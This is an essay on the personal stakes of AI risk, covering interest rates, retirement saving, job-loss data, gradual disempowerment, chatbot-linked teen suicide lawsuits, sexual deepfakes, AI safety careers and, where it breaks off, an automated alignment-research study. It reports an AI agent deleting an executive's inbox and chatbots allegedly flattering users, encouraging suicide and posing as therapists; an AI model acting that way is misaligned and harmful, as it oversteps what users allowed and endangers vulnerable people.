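Here s measures how quickly extra money loses its value, as in Jones's models, and equals 1 if each doubling of consumption makes people equally better off. The real interest rate is 3% if impatience is 1% a year, s is 1, growth is 2% and there is no extinction risk. If growth rises to 10%, the interest rate rises to 11%. If growth stays at 2% but people expect a 5% yearly chance of extinction, the interest rate rises to 8%.

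Real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were far below such levels when Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first set out the argument online. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come. The first possibility is reassuring for a selfish saver. If the saver is sure of the second, they can bet on higher rates and profit as soon as other investors change their minds, which could happen well before any catastrophe.

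Rates have since risen. On 2 December 2026, the American government was paying 5.08% on ten-year loans, but this is poor evidence that markets now expect transformative AI. The figure isn't adjusted for inflation, and Xinhua linked the latest rise to jobs data and an expected increase in the Federal Reserve's own rate. AI companies' heavy borrowing for data centres may also have pushed rates up, even if the public doesn't expect AI to make them rich or kill them.

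The theory may also be wrong. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the interest rate on the safest loans falls to nearly zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares grows from 6% to more than 20%. His model allows for differences between people, whereas the simple formula treats everyone as an average person. If AI makes a few owners extremely rich and might leave everyone else without wages, most people have a strong reason to put their savings into safe loans, and this extra lending pushes the rate down.

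Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) makes another objection. The formula assumes that extra money is worth less to people when they are richer, but growth can also bring new things to buy. A 50-year-old who expects AI to produce a $200,000 treatment for ageing in 2045 may want money more then than now. They would save more, which would push interest rates down.

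People who fear extinction may also not borrow as heavily as the argument requires, because they will be in serious trouble if the world doesn't end. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction still has a 90% chance of having to repay the loan, so they may reasonably plan for the future in which they survive. This weakens the link between fear of AI and interest rates less as people come to think extinction is more likely.

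Long-term bonds, which people often buy for safety, lose value when interest rates rise. A promise to pay $100 in 30 years is worth about $55 today at an interest rate of 2%, but only about $23 at 5%. If Chow and colleagues are right, a saver who sells AI shares to buy 30-year bonds could still lose heavily because of AI. Short-term bonds would lose much less value.

### Should a worried person stop saving for retirement?

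Saving for retirement makes sense unless there is a high chance that the saver will be dead by then, or that AI will have made everyone so rich that savings no longer matter. If a 35-year-old invests $1 at 4% a year after inflation, it grows to $3.24 by age 65. The table shows how the average result changes with the chance that the money will be useless by then.

| Chance the money is useless | Average value of $1 after 30 years | Equivalent yearly return |
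|---|---|---|
| 0% | $3.24 | 4% |
| 10% | $2.92 | 3.6% |
| 50% | $1.62 | 1.6% |
| 69% | $1.00 | 0% |

A 10% chance of an AI catastrophe lowers the return on savings about as much as an extra fund fee of 0.4% a year. That might justify saving slightly less, but hardly anyone would abandon their pension over such a fee. At a 50% chance, someone already reluctant to save could reasonably spend more now. If an employer adds 50 cents to each dollar a worker saves, the worker gets back $1.50 per dollar saved even in the 69% row.

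These averages don't show how much worse one mistake is than the other. Someone who saves $5,000 a year from 35 to 65 at the same 4% return ends up with about $280,000. According to Money Talks News, the investment research firm Morningstar puts the highest safe first-year withdrawal at 3.9% for people retiring in 2026, which would provide about $10,900 a year from those savings. If the worried person stops saving and the world carries on as usual, they lose that income when they may be too old to work. Saving until the world ends would mean they had given up $5,000 of spending each year, which most people with a comfortable income would barely regret.

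The hope of abundance is also a weak reason to stop saving. AI could make goods so cheap that a small pension buys a luxurious life, but it could also reduce wages (see the next section) while enriching shareholders, and savings would then matter more than they do now. A worker who expects this has a reason to own some AI shares, since they might do well just when wages fall. Owning too many would expose the worker to another November 2026, so holding them through a broad fund is a sensible compromise.

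A 60-year-old will need their savings soon, so there is little time for AI to make them useless, and a crash just before retirement is the more pressing danger. A 25-year-old faces four decades of uncertainty and has more reason to value savings they can reach early. They could take the full employer contribution first, then put part of any further savings in an ordinary account, where they could use it for retraining, a medical treatment or a year without work.

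## Does the risk of losing my job give me a reason to care about AI safety?

For most people of working age, future wages are worth far more than savings. A 35-year-old who earns $60,000 a year will earn another $1.8 million by age 65 if nothing changes. Most people who lose a job find other work, so few lose all of that. But someone who has to take a job paying $40,000 loses $20,000 a year for as long as the difference lasts.

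An AI can replace a worker by doing exactly what its owner wants, which makes job loss different from most other risks from AI.

### What has happened to jobs so far

AI had not caused mass unemployment in the United States by the middle of 2026, but young people in some occupations were doing badly. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. It followed a fixed set of firms with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers in total, and sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do.

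Total employment at these firms rose by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. Among workers aged 22 to 25, it fell by 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by 10% in the other three groups. The exposed occupations therefore had 19% fewer young workers in 2026 than if they had grown as fast as the rest. Older workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap.

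The 19% gap arose mainly because employers hired fewer beginners, so it doesn't measure a young worker's chance of being fired. Young people in the most exposed jobs became less likely to leave or lose them. This evidence is therefore less worrying for a 24-year-old programmer with a job than for a student who hopes to become one.

The decline was also concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising in occupations where they mostly use it to help with their own work. A worker can ask which applies to their job, although an average for a whole occupation may not hold at a particular employer.

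In the longest-running sample studied by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, young people's employment grew 18 percentage points less in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. They don't claim that AI caused the gap. Adjusting for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees halves it to 9 points. Also adjusting for interest rates and remote work reduces it to 8, which is small enough that chance could explain it. Differences in education might explain the gap instead of AI, or they might be part of how AI affects employment, since language models are good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks.

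The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records, which overrepresent large firms. But Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, also found a decline in American government administrative records, with early-career employment falling by 12% in the most exposed industries and states over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release.

Unemployment figures are more reassuring. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used a national household survey to study graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026. Unemployment in this group is always nearly two percentage points higher in summer, when new graduates start looking for work, so Fairlie and Wu compared 2026 with the previous four summers. They found no spike, and no significant rise compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. Counting graduates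 who wanted a job but had not started looking as unemployed raised the rate by nearly two points, but this wider measure showed no significant rise either.

These results can all be true at once. Across all occupations, the number of 22-to-25-year-olds at ADP's firms fell by only 2%, because growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the loss. A graduate who wanted to write software and now manages a shop may earn much less than they had hoped, but would not show up in unemployment figures.

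### Is remote work to blame?

Part of the fall in junior hiring may be due to remote work rather than AI. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. They point out that the jobs AI can do are largely the jobs people can do from home. Software developers rank near the top on both measures and electricians near the bottom. Beginners need supervision and learn by watching others, both of which are harder remotely, so employers whose staff work from home may prefer to hire experienced people.

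Looking at AI alone, Lambert and Schindler found that by 2025 juniors' share of new hires had fallen about 5 percentage points more in jobs highly exposed to AI than in less exposed ones. They found about the same difference when they looked at remote work alone. When they included both, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often too small to distinguish from chance.

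The timing supports them. The economist David Deming told OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out. But the gap in ADP's records widened from 15% to 19% between July 2025 and June 2026, long after the move to remote work. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work to their data, the 18-point difference fell only to 15 points.

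The two causes may be connected. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* suggests that the pandemic split junior office jobs into separate, routine, machine-readable tasks, which were easier to hand to AI.

Lambert and Schindler's result covers only the balance between junior and senior hiring up to 2025. If AI led a firm to hire fewer of both in equal proportion, their measure would not change. The result is good evidence that AI did not cause the whole decline, but it doesn't show that any particular worker's job is safe.

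### When a better AI costs someone their job

Suppose a company uses AI to translate instruction manuals and pays a translator to check the drafts. The AI makes a serious mistake on one page in 100, and each mistake costs the company $2,000 in refunds and complaints. The translator costs $8 a page and catches nine mistakes out of ten. Checking is worthwhile when

**chance of a mistake × share caught × cost of a mistake > cost of checking**

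Here the left-hand side is 1% × 90% × $2,000 = $18 a page, which is more than the $8 that checking costs, so the company keeps the translator. If a better AI makes a serious mistake on only one page in 1,000, checking saves just $1.80 a page, and the company saves money by letting the translator go. The job disappears once serious mistakes occur on fewer than about one page in 225.

Some of those mistakes come from a lack of skill rather than a failure of alignment, but better alignment could have the same effect. For example, an AI that has learned to say honestly when it is unsure might mark one page in ten as doubtful. If those pages contain nearly all the mistakes, the company can check only them and cut its checking work by nine-tenths. Likewise, an AI agent that always follows instructions is a better substitute for a human assistant than one that might delete an executive's inbox,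 as Summer Yue's did.

Companies have reason to keep paying translators to check pages for longer when mistakes cost more. If a mistake in a leaflet for a medicine costs the company $200,000 on average, checking is worthwhile until fewer than one page in 22,500 contains a mistake. Cheap translation might also lead companies to translate much more. But if a translator who used to write 8 pages a day can check 40, the company must translate five times as many pages to keep the same number of translators.

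*Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) found a similar pattern in what employers say they would do. Managers at 1,435 German firms were asked to imagine needing more capacity for work that beginners usually do. Some managers, chosen at random, read that the work was routine, such as maintaining data. The others read that it required judgement, such as preparing recommendations for individual customers. On a five-point scale, managers who read about work requiring judgement were 0.54 points less willing to use AI instead of hiring someone. They also rated human checking 0.15 points more important, although managers already thought it very important for routine work.

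This was a hypothetical decision, and managers may act differently when they have to pay. Wanting AI's work checked also doesn't necessarily create jobs. Rost and Stephany had predicted that firms would hire more experienced people to supervise AI, but managers on average expected AI to reduce hiring of experienced staff as well, though by less than hiring of beginners. Firms with falling sales were especially likely to expect cuts, so some managers may be attributing to AI cuts they would have made anyway.

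A translator who is sure to be replaced may still have a selfish reason to want safer AI, because it could save their life. Suppose a safety improvement would make them lose their job a year earlier and cost them $20,000, which gives them a reason to oppose it. If they value avoiding death at $10 million, the improvement is still worth having if it reduces their chance of being killed by AI by more than 0.2 percentage points. If they put that chance at 2%, they should accept the trade if the improvement removes more than a tenth of the risk. If they put it at 1 in 1,100, they should refuse, since even removing the whole risk would be worth only about $9,000 to them.

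### Can slower or supervised AI protect wages?

Supporters of AI safety can reply that many safety measures also delay the replacement of workers. If a company must test a system for a year before selling it, people in the affected occupations can earn their current wages for another year. If the translator is 55 and would otherwise have to take a job paying $20,000 less a year, a three-year delay is worth $60,000 to them, and they are three years closer to retirement when it ends.

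The same delay may do little for a 22-year-old. It helps if they use the time to learn something else, but it hurts if it leads them to spend three years training for work that is about to disappear. Delay also postpones whatever the worker would gain from AI as a customer or a patient. And a system that passes every safety test can still replace the same number of people afterwards.

Rules that require human oversight can protect some jobs for longer. If the law requires a qualified translator to approve every medicine leaflet, the company has to keep one even when checking is no longer profitable. How many jobs this saves depends on the wording. A company could obey a loosely written rule by having one person click "approve" on 2,000 pages a day, which would protect neither patients nor translators.

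These rules improve safety only while people catch mistakes that the AI misses. After that, they protect jobs at the customer's expense, as some licensing rules already do. Customers might accept the cost for medicines but would probably resist it for instruction manuals. Foreign companies that don't have to employ a checker could also charge less.

### Gradual disempowerment

Losing a wage might also mean losing political influence. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their societies without any AI rebelling or suddenly becoming much more powerful. Their argument has six steps:

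1. Economies, governments and cultures mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If AI does the work instead, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
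5. Trouble spreads from one system to another. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on changing laws and public opinion.
6. Eventually people can no longer command resources or affect decisions, and may struggle even to feed themselves.

About 60% of American national income goes to workers, so to raise revenue the government needs its people to be employed, healthy and reasonably cooperative. If it got most of its revenue from taxing AI companies, it would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted, and a strike would no longer threaten it.

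Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes. In the milder one, people stay rich through shares or government payments but have less and less say over the economy. In the worse one, AI companies outbid people for land and energy, and many people can't afford necessities in a country that looks wealthy.

A critic can dispute the premise that AI will keep improving until it can do almost everything. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of this kind assume uninterrupted progress. If progress stalled while employers still needed people for a third of all work, those people could still strike and would still pay taxes. So far, the payroll records show employers hiring fewer beginners in some occupations, which is far from an economy that doesn't need workers.

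Another objection is that political power doesn't depend only on work. Pensioners don't work, yet governments pay them generously because they vote. But pensioners live in countries that depend on other people's work. Norway has remained a democracy despite its enormous oil income, but it was already a democracy when it found oil, and it still needs its workers. Several monarchies around the Persian Gulf also depend on oil income, and their citizens have little say in government. These cases suggest that strong democratic institutions can survive large oil revenues, but they don't show that democracy would continue if human work were no longer needed.

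Well-aligned AI might also help people defend themselves. A voter could ask an AI adviser which party's plans would leave them poorer, or use it to organise a campaign. This would help only if ordinary people had advisers about as good as those of the companies and officials they opposed. Kulveit and colleagues argue that making each system do what its designers intend is not enough, since the designers may intend to replace workers. They also say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the whole process.

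If the decline took 40 years, a 25-year-old could spend most of their life in it, while a 60-year-old might not live to see much of it. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely such a decline is, but the possibility gives workers a personal stake in how countries govern AI, even if alignment succeeds and their own jobs last until they retire.

### Which remedies belong to AI safety?

Most of the measures that would protect a worker's income are outside AI safety. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes how AI could replace workers and leave people unable to afford basic needs. It attributes much of the remedy to steps taken after the technology is developed, such as managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people's needs are met.

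| Measure | Field | Likely effect on a worker |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | AI safety | Fewer dangerous failures, but possibly faster replacement |
| Testing before release | AI safety | Some delay before replacement |
| Human approval of risky decisions | AI safety and labour law | Some checking jobs last longer |
| Notice periods and redundancy pay | Labour law | More time and money to find other work |
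| Unemployment benefits and paid retraining | Welfare | Part of the lost wage replaced for a time |
| Lower taxes on wages, higher taxes on AI profits | Tax | Employing people becomes cheaper compared with using AI |
| A basic income for everyone | Tax and welfare | Some income without a job |

Taxes already affect the choice between a person and a machine. An American employer who pays a $60,000 salary also pays about $4,600 in payroll tax, but owes no such tax on an AI subscription. Removing the payroll tax would make the employee about 7% cheaper. That could save a job when the employee and the AI cost nearly the same, but not when the AI costs a tenth as much.

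Benefits and redundancy pay also suit a selfish worker because they pay out regardless of what caused the job loss. A 23-year-old whose employer stopped hiring beginners doesn't need to know whether AI or remote work was responsible.

### What a worker can do alone

The safest step is to save enough to live on while looking for work. Someone who spends $3,000 a month needs $18,000 to last six months. Savings make job loss less harmful, though not less likely, and the worker still has the money if the job lasts.

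A worker in an exposed occupation also has reason to be wary of resigning without another offer. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, found that since language models arrived, job-finding and job-switching rates have fallen more for Americans highly exposed to AI than for other groups. People who already have a job can wait for the right opening, and ADP's records suggest that most are not being forced out of their jobs.

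Working near experienced colleagues is an easy precaution for beginners. Lambert and Schindler cite research in which software engineers received 18% more feedback when they sat near their co-workers, and younger engineers improved most. If remote work caused the fall in junior hiring, working in person addresses the cause directly. Even if AI caused it, beginners still gain the experience that employers seem to want.

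Retraining is less certain. A $5,000 course that lowers someone's chance of a $60,000 loss pays for itself only if it cuts that chance by more than 8 percentage points, unless it also leads to better pay. The German experiment suggests choosing work that needs judgement and knowledge of particular customers, and the American data suggest occupations where AI helps people more than it replaces them. But nobody knows how much either choice would reduce the risk, and an occupation that looks safe now may not be safe in ten years.

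Supporting AI safety would do the least for a worker's own wage, except for the few who find jobs in the field (discussed in a later section). One person can hardly change how fast companies adopt AI, and if AI safety work succeeds, they might lose their job sooner. Joining a union is more likely to help, because a union can bargain with their employer over notice, retraining and who checks the AI's work. In a workplace of 30 people, one more member can noticeably strengthen the union's bargaining position.

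## What is at stake for my children and other relatives?

Many parents worry more about what AI will do to their children than about their own jobs. Whether this worry is selfish depends on how a child's welfare relates to the parent's own.

Aristotle wrote that parents love their children as part of themselves. If he was right, a daughter's welfare is part of her mother's own good, and protecting her is self-interested. On another view, close to Broad's self-referential altruism, the mother protects her daughter out of concern for another person, though she has such concern for only a few people. Suppose a dying mother can choose between two outcomes. In one, her daughter lives happily, but the mother is told that her daughter has died. In the other, her daughter dies, but the mother is told that her daughter is well. Most parents would choose the first. On Aristotle's view, that choice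 makes the mother's own life go better even though she dies in grief, while on the other view she gives up her peace of mind for someone else.

Aristotle's view makes sacrifice hard to explain, because a father who spends his savings on his daughter's treatment loses nothing overall if her gain is also his. But the strict reading, on which only his own losses count, seems to leave too much out. A reasonable compromise is that a child's life is part of the parent's good, but not all of it.

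### The sums with two children

The table is for a British man of 45 with sons aged 10 and 12. It is based on the same assumptions as the earlier life-table comparison: a 5% chance that AI kills everyone ten years from now, and a value of $10 million for each life.

| Whose lives the father counts | Expected loss | Value of cutting the risk by 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Only his own | 1.3 years | $1,000 |
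| His own, and his sons' at half value | 4.2 years | $2,000 |
| All three equally | 7.2 years | $3,000 |

The loss grows faster in years than in dollars because each son would lose more than twice as many years of life as his father, while the dollar value is $10 million for every death.

On the strict reading of self-interest, a father's grief for his two sons counts only if he outlives one of them. He would not grieve after a catastrophe that killed him and both sons, so strict self-interest gives him more reason to worry about dangers to his sons that he would survive.

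Counting the boys hardly changes the result of the third test. A citizen who alone paid $1,200 towards national safety measures would get about 0.002 cents' worth of protection, instead of less than 0.001 cents' worth.

### Why children's stakes differ

A child born in 2026 will be 24 in 2050 and has a good chance of living to 2100. In the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert forecast, more than half of this century's risk of an AI catastrophe comes after 2050, when today's 45-year-olds will be about 70 or older, if they are still alive.

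Children also have less choice about the systems that affect them. Schools pick the software their students use, and a classmate can put a child's photograph into an image generator without asking.

An old person who would otherwise want AI soon may prefer to wait if he cares about his children or grandchildren. The 80-year-old in the earlier example faces a 20% AI risk. Waiting a year would cut that risk by 2 percentage points, but he needs a cut of about 4.5 points for the wait to be in his own interest. If he gives one young grandchild's survival the same weight as his own, the cut he needs falls to about 2.2 points, because the grandchild is very unlikely to die of anything else that year. With two grandchildren it falls to 1.5, so he should wait. This assumes that people use the extra year to make the system safer.

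### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, which runs an app for talking to invented characters. She alleges that he became dependent on a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character and withdrew from his family. In CBS News' *AI company, Google settle lawsuit over Florida teen's suicide*, she says that the chatbot engaged in sexual role-play and posed as a licensed psychotherapist, and that the app had no way to alert an adult.

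In May 2025 the judge let most of her claims proceed and was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. Lawyers disagree about whether the judge also treated the chatbot as a product, which matters because product liability law does not cover services. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the judge did. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* reports that the judge left the question open.

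In January 2026 Garcia agreed to settle with Character.AI, its founders and Google, which had licensed the company's technology. Duffy (2026) reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the defendants also settled four other cases and that the terms were not available. Because of the settlement, no court decided whether the chatbot contributed to Sewell's death.

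In autumn 2025, Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. It filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and chose a buyer for the app on 2 December, subject to a judge's approval. State attorneys general had opposed any sale of children's chat records, and the buyer will not get the accounts or data of under-18s, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*.

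### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in spring 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August, alleging that ChatGPT isolated him from his family and encouraged him to take his own life. Their *First Amended Complaint* makes seven claims, including defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death.

OpenAI denies that it is to blame, arguing that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT caused or contributed to his death, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. *Raine v. OpenAI*, an online encyclopedia article, reports that OpenAI also claims he had had suicidal thoughts for years and that ChatGPT referred him to crisis resources more than 100 times. OpenAI also says that the original complaint quoted selected parts of his chats that need more context. Both sides therefore accept that the conversations took place but disagree about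 what the full record shows.

On 30 January 2026, a San Francisco judge grouped the Raines' case with about a dozen others that raise similar questions. The order paused the cases until the court assigned a trial judge, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). In October, lawyers filed four more suits that they expected to join the group. The order did not address whether the claims were true, and the Raines' allegations remain unproven.

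### What the lawsuits can and cannot tell a parent

Parents cannot use the number of lawsuits to estimate the danger to their own child. In a Pew Research Center survey that Duffy cites, nearly a third of American teenagers say they use chatbots daily. More than 1,000 Americans aged 13 to 17 die by suicide each year. If chatbots had no effect, we would still expect about 300 of those who died to have used chatbots daily.

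Chat records are better evidence because they can show whether a chatbot tried to dissuade a child in danger or went along with him, though they can't show what would have happened without the chatbot.

Surveys show how many teenagers use AI companions, chatbots that people talk to as they would to a friend, but provide little evidence about harm. In 2025 Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, surveyed 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17. About 72% had tried an AI companion, and roughly a third had used one for friendship, conversation practice, emotional support or romance. In a four-week trial of 981 adults by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, people who chose to spend more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier. This doesn't show that ChatGPT made them lonelier, since lonely people may also use chatbots more, and the effect on teenagers could be different.

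Adult relatives may be at risk too. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five wrongful death claims from an early group of eight lawsuits, and three concerned adults, aged 23, 26 and 48. A person can also be harmed by a chatbot that only a relative uses. In August 2025 a man in Connecticut killed his mother and then himself, and lawyers in that case argue that ChatGPT made his mental illness worse. (For elderly relatives, the fraud described earlier is a more common danger.)

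Several of these lawsuits blame sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A chatbot trained to please users may go along with a delusion or a suicidal thought. Reducing this tendency is an alignment problem that developers can work on now, so AI safety work directly addresses the alleged cause.

### Sexual images made from ordinary photographs

Some apps can turn a photograph of a clothed child into a fake nude. Thorn, an American child-protection organisation, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 in 2024. One in eight said they knew somebody who had been a target of such images, and one in 17 said it had happened to them. These figures are self-reported, and some victims never find out.

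Keeping a child's photographs off public pages gives strangers fewer to turn into sexual images, but it won't stop a classmate from taking one with a phone. A parent can do more by telling the child in advance that they won't be in trouble if someone makes such an image of them, so that they ask for help early. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American charity, runs a free service that helps participating websites find and remove sexual images of minors.

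As with fraud, alignment alone would not solve this problem. Developers can refuse to build or sell these tools, and governments can punish people who use them. The Take It Down Act, an American law passed in 2025, makes it a crime to publish such images and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

### What children gain

AI can also help children learn, depending on how it is set up. In a trial led by Hamsa Bastani, nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with one that gave teacher-designed hints, or with neither. The ordinary chatbot improved practice scores by 48% and the hint-giving version by 127%. But in a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without a chatbot. The hint-giving version largely avoided this harm but didn't raise exam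 scores.

Results were better when AI assisted a human teacher. In a trial with 900 tutors and 1,800 pupils, researchers at Stanford University gave some tutors an AI system that suggested what to say next. Pupils whose tutors had the system were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and the gain was 9 points for pupils of the lowest-rated tutors.

A parent who banned all AI would give up these benefits. It makes more sense to distinguish between a tutoring program that gives hints and an AI companion that is available all night.

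### What a parent can do, and what they can't

A parent can reduce a child's exposure to chatbots in an evening, but nobody can reduce the risk of extinction that quickly. Suppose a teenager has a 6-in-100,000 chance of dying by suicide in a given year, roughly the American average, and heavy use of a companion chatbot raises this by a tenth. The second figure is invented. Preventing that use would be worth 0.000006 × $10 million = $60 a year, enough to justify an hour's effort. For a child whose ordinary risk is ten times higher, perhaps because of severe depression, the same calculation gives $600. Parents who already know that a child is struggling therefore have the strongest reason to act.

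Since September 2025, OpenAI has let parents link their ChatGPT account to a teenager's. Parents can block the teenager's access during set hours, switch off some features and receive an alert if the system detects signs of serious distress. These controls can limit use of one account, but there is little independent evidence that they prevent harm. A teenager can refuse the link, open another account or use a different chatbot. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) opens by disputing the company's page about parental controls.

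In a more recent case, Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. His parents allege that he had asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days earlier and that OpenAI never alerted them, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). Without an alert, they had little reason to be suspicious, since for nearly three years he had mostly asked about homework, cameras and hiking routes. No court has tested their account.

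Parents can act before they get an alert by keeping phones out of bedrooms at night, asking what their child talks to chatbots about, and locking away medicines and guns. Asking a child directly about suicidal thoughts does not put the idea into their head. In the United States and Canada, anyone worried about themselves or a relative can call or text 988 at any hour.

Other protections have to come from developers or the law. A parent can't make a chatbot end a dangerous conversation or stop it from posing as a therapist, and checking users' ages is the company's job. In October 2026, eight American states sued OpenAI over its safety claims. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent or adequate age checks. If such suits succeed, they could protect children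 whose parents never open the settings page.

### Should AI risk affect the choice to have children?

A young man who works on AI safety has written that he doesn't expect to raise a family. He thinks AI will more likely than not kill everyone within 20 years, and that if it doesn't, the world will be so different that he won't have the family life he had hoped for. A critic replied that anyone who wants children has a better than 90% chance of raising them in a fairly normal way. She put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at about 1%, and the chance that it would then kill everyone at about 5%, so the chance of both is about 1 in 2,000.

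They therefore disagree mostly about AI, not parenthood. The median expert estimates a 2% chance of catastrophe by 2050, which would give a child born now at least a 98% chance of reaching adulthood without one. The extra risk is real, since fewer than 1% of American children die before 18 from all causes, but few people would give up a family they wanted because of it.

Some people would have children even if the risk were much higher. A critic pointed out that people still had children when about half of them died before 15. The father of a two-year-old wrote that if the world ended tomorrow, he would still have loved their time together, and that he believed his son would rather have lived than not.

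Others object that parents in the past hoped each child would survive, which is different from having a child you expect to die at ten. Someone who disagreed replied that he would have wanted his parents to have him even if they had known he would die at ten. No one can ask the child beforehand, but on the person-affecting view, a child who is never born loses nothing, so potential parents can decide based on their own wishes, as long as they expect any child they have to be glad to be alive. Someone who thinks AI might make people suffer for a very long time has a stronger reason to hesitate than someone who fears only an early death.

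Self-interest can also be a reason not to have children. One person feared feeling helpless with a baby they could not protect, and expected that caring for it would leave less time to work on AI safety. The concern about time applies only to the few people who do that work.

Another suggestion is to wait to have children until the danger has passed. A 25-year-old can wait five years without giving up much, and will know more about AI by then. A 38-year-old woman who waits that long might have no children at all, so the delay would make sense for her only if she thought AI was much more dangerous than most forecasters do.

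## Is AI safety good for a career, a research record or a business?

Some people gain directly from AI safety because they work in the field, publish research on it or sell products that depend on it. They can keep these gains even if their work makes nobody safer, and they don't have to share them with the rest of the country, so the free-riding problem largely disappears.

### Jobs and fellowships

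The field is small. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that it had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, with 600 doing technical research and 500 doing other work such as governance and advocacy. In 2022 there were about 400. One commenter thought the 2025 total was much too low because it left out dozens of organisations.

On these figures, the field gained roughly 230 jobs a year. By comparison, about 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 round of a single training programme, MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), according to *MATS fellow selection* (2026). MATS pairs each fellow with an experienced researcher in Berkeley or London. Its *Summer 2026* lists 120 places, so about one applicant in 18 got in.

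Anthropic runs a similar programme for people who want to do AI safety research. Applicants need no publications or earlier experience in machine learning (Rumage, 2026, *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*).

| | MATS | Anthropic Fellows Program |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 10 to 12 weeks | 4 months |
| Pay | $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals and travel | $3,850 a week |
| Money for computing | Up to $16,000 a month | About $15,000 a month |
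| What happened to earlier fellows | 80% of those who finished before 2025 work in AI safety or security | 25% to 50% received job offers |

Over a full year, Anthropic's stipend would come to about $200,000 and MATS's to about $77,000. The median American computer research scientist earned roughly $140,000 in 2024, according to official statistics. A recent graduate would do well on either stipend, but many working engineers would take a pay cut to join MATS. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, said most of its job offers were between £65,000 and £145,000 a year. Leading AI companies often pay experienced researchers much more.

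Suppose an application to MATS takes 20 hours, which the applicant values at $50 an hour. With a 1 in 18 chance of getting in, applying is worthwhile only if a place is worth at least $18,000 more to them than whatever else they would do that summer. The stipend for twelve weeks is about $17,700 and housing is free, so applying is just worthwhile for a student who would otherwise earn nothing. An engineer who makes $12,000 a month would earn about $15,500 less during the fellowship, so the fellowship would have to improve their later career a great deal. Strong candidates have a better chance than 1 in 18, and people rejected at an early stage lose less time.

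The 80% figure comes from MATS itself, in *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*. It is encouraging but doesn't show how much the fellowship helped, because people who can beat 17 others to a place would probably have found good jobs anyway, though perhaps not in AI safety. *Where do MATS alumni go?* warns that a 2025 survey of former fellows drew responses mostly from successful ones. At Anthropic, at least half of earlier fellows received no offer, and Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026* (2026) reports that the company doesn't guarantee fellows a job.

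AI safety is a good career bet mainly for people with strong technical skills and little to give up. Unsuccessful applicants who have learned to train and test language models can use those skills in other AI jobs, but someone who has spent two years preparing for a governance job at one of a few small charities has fewer alternatives.

### Could AI do the work instead?

Alignment researchers could also lose their jobs to AI. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents a task that people in the field do now. They chose ten common faults in language models, including deception and sycophancy, and had the agents look for ways to train each fault out of a small model. The procedure for each fault was as follows:

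1. Five agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, read a summary of earlier research.
2. Each agent proposed a training method and wrote the code for it.
3. The agent retrained the small model for about half an hour on one chip.
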